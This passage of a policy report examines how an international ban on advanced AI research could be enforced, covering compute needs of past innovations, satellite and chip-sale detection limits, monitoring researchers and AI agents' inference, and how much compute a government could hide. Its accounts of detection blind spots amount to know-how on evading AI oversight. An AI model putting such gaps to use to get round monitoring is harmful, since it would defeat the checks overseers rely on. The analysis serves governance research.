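| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping existing algorithms and data secret |

For covert projects, Scher ranks intelligence-gathering directly after whistleblowers, starting with people and organisations that governments already consider high-risk. Interviews and international search warrants come next, and stings come last, just after polygraphs. He doesn't explain each placing, but the order fits the historical cases, in which human sources and intelligence services, not stings, exposed secret weapons programmes. Stings still rank above the methods Scher found least promising, which he left out. The ranking is one researcher's judgment, and nobody has tested these methods against people doing forbidden AI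 research.

Scher prefers automated checks for declared companies. An AI program could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not need to see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure the program saw all the code and that nobody could trick it.

Scher also thinks inspectors should review the training methods used on monitored chips. Under the draft treaty, they might compare each medium-sized training run with a list of approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. This could expose a secret laboratory that needed a monitored cluster to use its discovery. It would not help against a project with a large enough cluster of its own, and he considers secret data centres the hardest challenge.

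Scher expects a ban to have a large effect even on people nobody is watching, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. He guesses that effort on the most advanced AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on whether enforcement is credible.

No data support the guess, but much depends on it. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about two years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, which is doubtful, the same fall would take 21 years at 10% of the effort and 210 years at 1%. The people who continued would also be those the law deterred least. A ban could therefore slow AI research a great deal without making the remaining research any easier to find.

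### How little computing an experiment needs

A secret AI laboratory needs chips to test its ideas, and the number it needs determines how large a physical trace it leaves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He used the original papers to estimate how many calculations each innovation took and how powerful the researchers' hardware was. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips.

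The transformer was among the cheapest. Its inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. The experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Eight H100s at full speed could repeat them in

4 × 10¹⁹ / (8 × 10¹⁵) = 5,000 seconds

or 83 minutes.

A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of calculations to develop, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of them still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

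Barnett's figures leave out some of the computing that research requires. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and later researchers often had to confirm that an innovation worked in larger models. He also had no data on innovations that companies kept private, or on techniques for improving a model after its main training. But many of these researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economise. A group short of chips might have managed with fewer, or looked for different ideas.

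The computing power of the hardware used to develop these innovations has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, which would be easier to notice than eight. But the trend is based on how many chips researchers use when chips are available, and they may need far fewer.

The institute's own reading of Barnett's data is that about two-thirds of the innovations needed less hardware than 16 H100s. The draft treaty's chip controls alone would therefore have prevented only about a third of them.

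### What satellites and sales records show

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well enforcement would work as dangerous AI came to need less computing. They define an *enforcement breaking point* as the level of computing at which an enforcement method stops working. They expect controls on known and new chips to last, because an inspector can check or switch off a known chip however small its cluster is, and only a handful of companies make new chips. Hidden existing chips are a bigger problem, because a smaller site is harder to tell from an ordinary building.

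| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | What a satellite could distinguish | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of that size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little, as the cooling resembles that of many hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

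The threshold for satellite detection, about 10 MW, comes from a single study of a program that searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this weakness and add that intelligence agencies may be able to see more than the public research suggests.

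Even so, the gap between a detectable site and a useful laboratory is enormous:

10,000 / 8 = 1,250

Satellites reliably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even if an intelligence agency's satellites could find sites a hundredth of that size, they would still miss a laboratory with eight H100s. Satellites could also miss forbidden training. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents running at full speed could reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about 12 days.

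Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses about the same amount of power day and night, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. The hypothetical check from the licensing example, which has a 1% false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about ten sites if it were run on 1,000 large data centres. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as a site with 100 H100-equivalents, and the check would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million.

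Sales records cover more chips but give less information about each one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's public map of large data centres, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only about 3 million, or 15%. An owner may keep its chips in dozens of buildings and rent them to other companies. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing, and that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it.

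Of the 4.5 million untraced chips, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to other owners, including some smaller companies that Epoch AI could probably identify with more work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for, and use this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit depends on the identified owners' honesty, since a government could run a secret project on a well-known company's chips. In the Megaspeed smuggling case, knowing the importer's name did not locate the missing processors.

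Tracing chips to their owners is still useful because it gives inspectors a list of companies to question, and they can ask any company that can't show them its chips to explain why. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly recommends using satellite images alongside other sources, to check the information in permits and company announcements. Few of these methods need a treaty. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally.

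All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined opponent could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Advances that pay off only at scale

A secret laboratory would be less dangerous if its discoveries were of little use without a large cluster. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that this is the case in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much efficiency each model lost. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the total was still below a hundredfold after they added estimates from other research.

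They then trained models of several sizes to compare the transformer with the LSTM, the design that it largely replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the amount of computing that developers used in 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data contributed 3.7. Because the gains multiply, their share of the total has to be worked out with logarithms:

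ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

If this is right, a group with few chips benefits much less from new algorithms than the usual estimates imply. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is a gain of about 1.5 times a year, rather than three. At that rate, the number of H100-equivalents needed in the earlier example would take nearly 16 years to fall from 10,000 to 14, instead of six years. The treaty's chip limits would stay useful for longer.

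However, the result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had about 29 million weights, while a leading model may have a trillion. The figure for balancing size and data also depends on developers having followed particular published recipes, which Gundlach and colleagues could not confirm for many models.

Researchers can also discover an advance at small scale even if it mainly helps large models. The transformer provided most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale, yet on Barnett's figures its inventors used less computing capacity than one H100 provides. A small secret group could have invented it, but would have had more trouble proving that it worked in large models. People in the industry report that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in bigger ones.

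An enforcer that misses a discovery may therefore still catch the discoverers when they need thousands of chips to test or use it. The review of training methods that Scher recommends is meant for this stage. It works only as long as useful advances need large clusters. Barnett's and Gundlach's studies both cover past methods of training language models, so they can't rule out a new approach that works well on a few chips.

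### The people who could do the work

Restricting chips would matter less if an enforcer could watch everyone able to do the research. Scher and colleagues estimated the number of such people by adding up the contributors named in publications on six leading models from American and Chinese companies. They counted 2,708, then raised the estimate to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. The people who matter most may be far fewer. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to develop a leading model. A broader count would include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, or even the millions or tens of millions who have basic technical knowledge of AI.

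An intelligence service could keep track of 150 or even 5,000 named people. If several well-known researchers left their jobs at once and stopped publishing, that would be some evidence of secret research, though people also retire or change careers. The draft treaty's monitoring of employment is designed to detect such changes. It would become less effective over time as new researchers learned the field and the list went out of date.

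One of the institute's researchers guesses that progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the 500 most important people stopped work, and calls this a gut estimate. At that rate, the tenfold drop in computing needs would take about six years, so watching those 500 people perfectly would slow the trend but not stop it.

A ban would also put many of these people out of work, giving them a reason to accept a secret offer. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful research. A similar programme for AI researchers would make secret offers less attractive and keep the researchers in regular contact with officials who might notice a change.

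The size of the team affects the chance of a leak as well. DeepSeek's paper on V3 has 199 authors. In the simple leak model, with one insider in a thousand leaking each year, a team that large would have a

1 − exp(−199 × 0.001 × 2) ≈ 33%

chance of exposure over two years, while a team of ten would have a 2% chance. At the lowest of Grimes's estimated leak rates, even the larger team would have less than a 0.2% chance. Scher and colleagues hope that insiders would be unusually willing to report, because some would fear that the project could kill them too. That could raise the leak rate, but a government would presumably try to recruit people who didn't share the fear.

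### When AI does the research

AI systems are taking over some of this work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these percentages, and outsiders can't easily check them, so they are better evidence of a rapid change than of the exact share.

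Scher observes that most AI research has required both human experts and chips, but that with sufficiently capable AI it would require only chips. If ten people and a large number of AI agents could replace DeepSeek's 199 authors, the chance of a leak over two years in the example would fall from 33% to 2%. An enforcer would also have fewer people to interview, recruit or approach in a sting.

The physical trace might not grow enough to compensate. AI agents think and write code through inference, which needs relatively few chips and uses the same kinds of chip as lawful commercial services. Inspectors could have a program read the questions and answers processed on declared chips and flag banned research. AI companies already scan for other forbidden uses this way. But finding no banned research would be weak evidence of compliance unless inspectors had found nearly all the chips that could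 run these agents.

Automation would make declared companies easier to monitor in some ways, though it could also make research at secret sites harder to detect. Reading everything an AI agent writes raises fewer legal and ethical objections than reading everything an employee writes, and an agent's work passes through computers that can keep a complete record.

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 would let people keep using existing models, which they thought were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. If Anthropic's figure is even roughly right, that assumption is no longer safe. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI became able to automate much of its own development, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive monitoring. They thought verification might then become much more expensive or even impossible.

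Scher suggests preventing this by restricting which models developers may train. One possible rule would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. He concedes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score might only mean the test was poor. The rule would also come too late for capable models that already exist.

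### How much a government could hide

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario based on a different kind of agreement. In its "Plan A", the United States and China bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, then continue to develop AI at a controlled pace. The project estimated that if China began preparing to cheat a year before the deal, and both sides did competent work, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

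In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. That hidden share is slightly above the top of the project's range, so it is closer to a pessimistic case than a typical one. The project's standard of "unambiguous evidence" is also high, so American intelligence might have good grounds for suspicion, or even a location to inspect, well before it could prove a violation.

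A small percentage can still be a lot of computing. The scenario assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. In the version of the story that includes a secret project, the project has about 500,000. If they could all work together at full speed, they would pass the draft treaty's upper limit in

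10²⁴ / (500,000 × 10¹⁵) = 2,000 seconds

or 33 minutes. That limit is deliberately low, and companies have already trained models that exceed it. But the calculation shows that a hidden stock of this size would be far more than a research laboratory.

The AI Futures Project is less worried, because it compares the secret project's computing power with everyone else's. If half of the world's chips were doing open AI research, the open researchers would have 200 times as much computing power as the secret project. Alexander reports that the group calculated a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that more research could improve the estimate considerably.

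One critic objected that the absolute amount of computing matters more than the share. A human brain does roughly as much calculation as one H100, so the project's median estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents might be enough to simulate more than a million people. The group answered that its median does not yet account for the chance of detection, and that secret projects can copy other people's algorithms but not their chips, which is why Plan A relies on adding chips rather than improving algorithms. This is only a partial answer, because Plan A also keeps research open, and the group accepts that a secret project would learn of any breakthrough. Another critic, the researcher Tom Davidson, pointed out that if the agreement collapsed, a large stock of restricted chips would be available for a sudden race.

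Alexander accepts that such an agreement can't last indefinitely. Once ordinary academic hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, he argues, neither side could trust the other, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks cheap measures could delay this point but that preventing it might require authoritarian methods. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two. The institute's treaty might have to last longer, so it depends more on the research ban to keep the computing power needed to train dangerous AI from falling.

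Critics of the treaty argue that states would sign it and then cheat. The institute's researchers answer that monitoring would find most of the chips and that fear of the consequences would deter cheating with the rest. One of them guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, and expects the number to fall as chips wear out and monitoring continues. The institute expects that leaders who believed in the danger would demand proof of compliance and might threaten to destroy the data centres of a country that couldn't provide it. It thinks the main obstacle for now is political will, not physical impossibility.

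This reply is stronger for large training projects than for research. Eight H100-equivalents would have been enough for half of Barnett's innovations, while the institute's range starts at 10,000. Threats also work best on governments that doubt the danger but fear the punishment. A government that shared the institute's view would have little reason to cheat, since it would expect everyone to die, itself included. And threatening any country that can't prove its innocence risks repeating the mistake of the 2003 Iraq war.

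Groups outside the treaty would not have promised to follow it. One reader asked the institute what would stop a wealthy drug cartel from buying up unused chips and hiring unemployed researchers. The institute's researchers called this a non-trivial problem, but replied that few chips would sit idle because they would still have lawful uses, and that few people have the necessary skills. They also expected governments to act against smuggling and recruitment much as they do with terrorist groups.

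Some people have suggested that international authorities run a closely supervised project of their own, with only as many chips as they think a secret project could have. This would help them estimate how far a secret project might have got, which would become harder to judge as years passed without open research. The institute has not taken a firm position. One of its researchers compares the idea to hiring people to test a building's security, but also worries that the authorities could end up creating the danger they were trying to measure.
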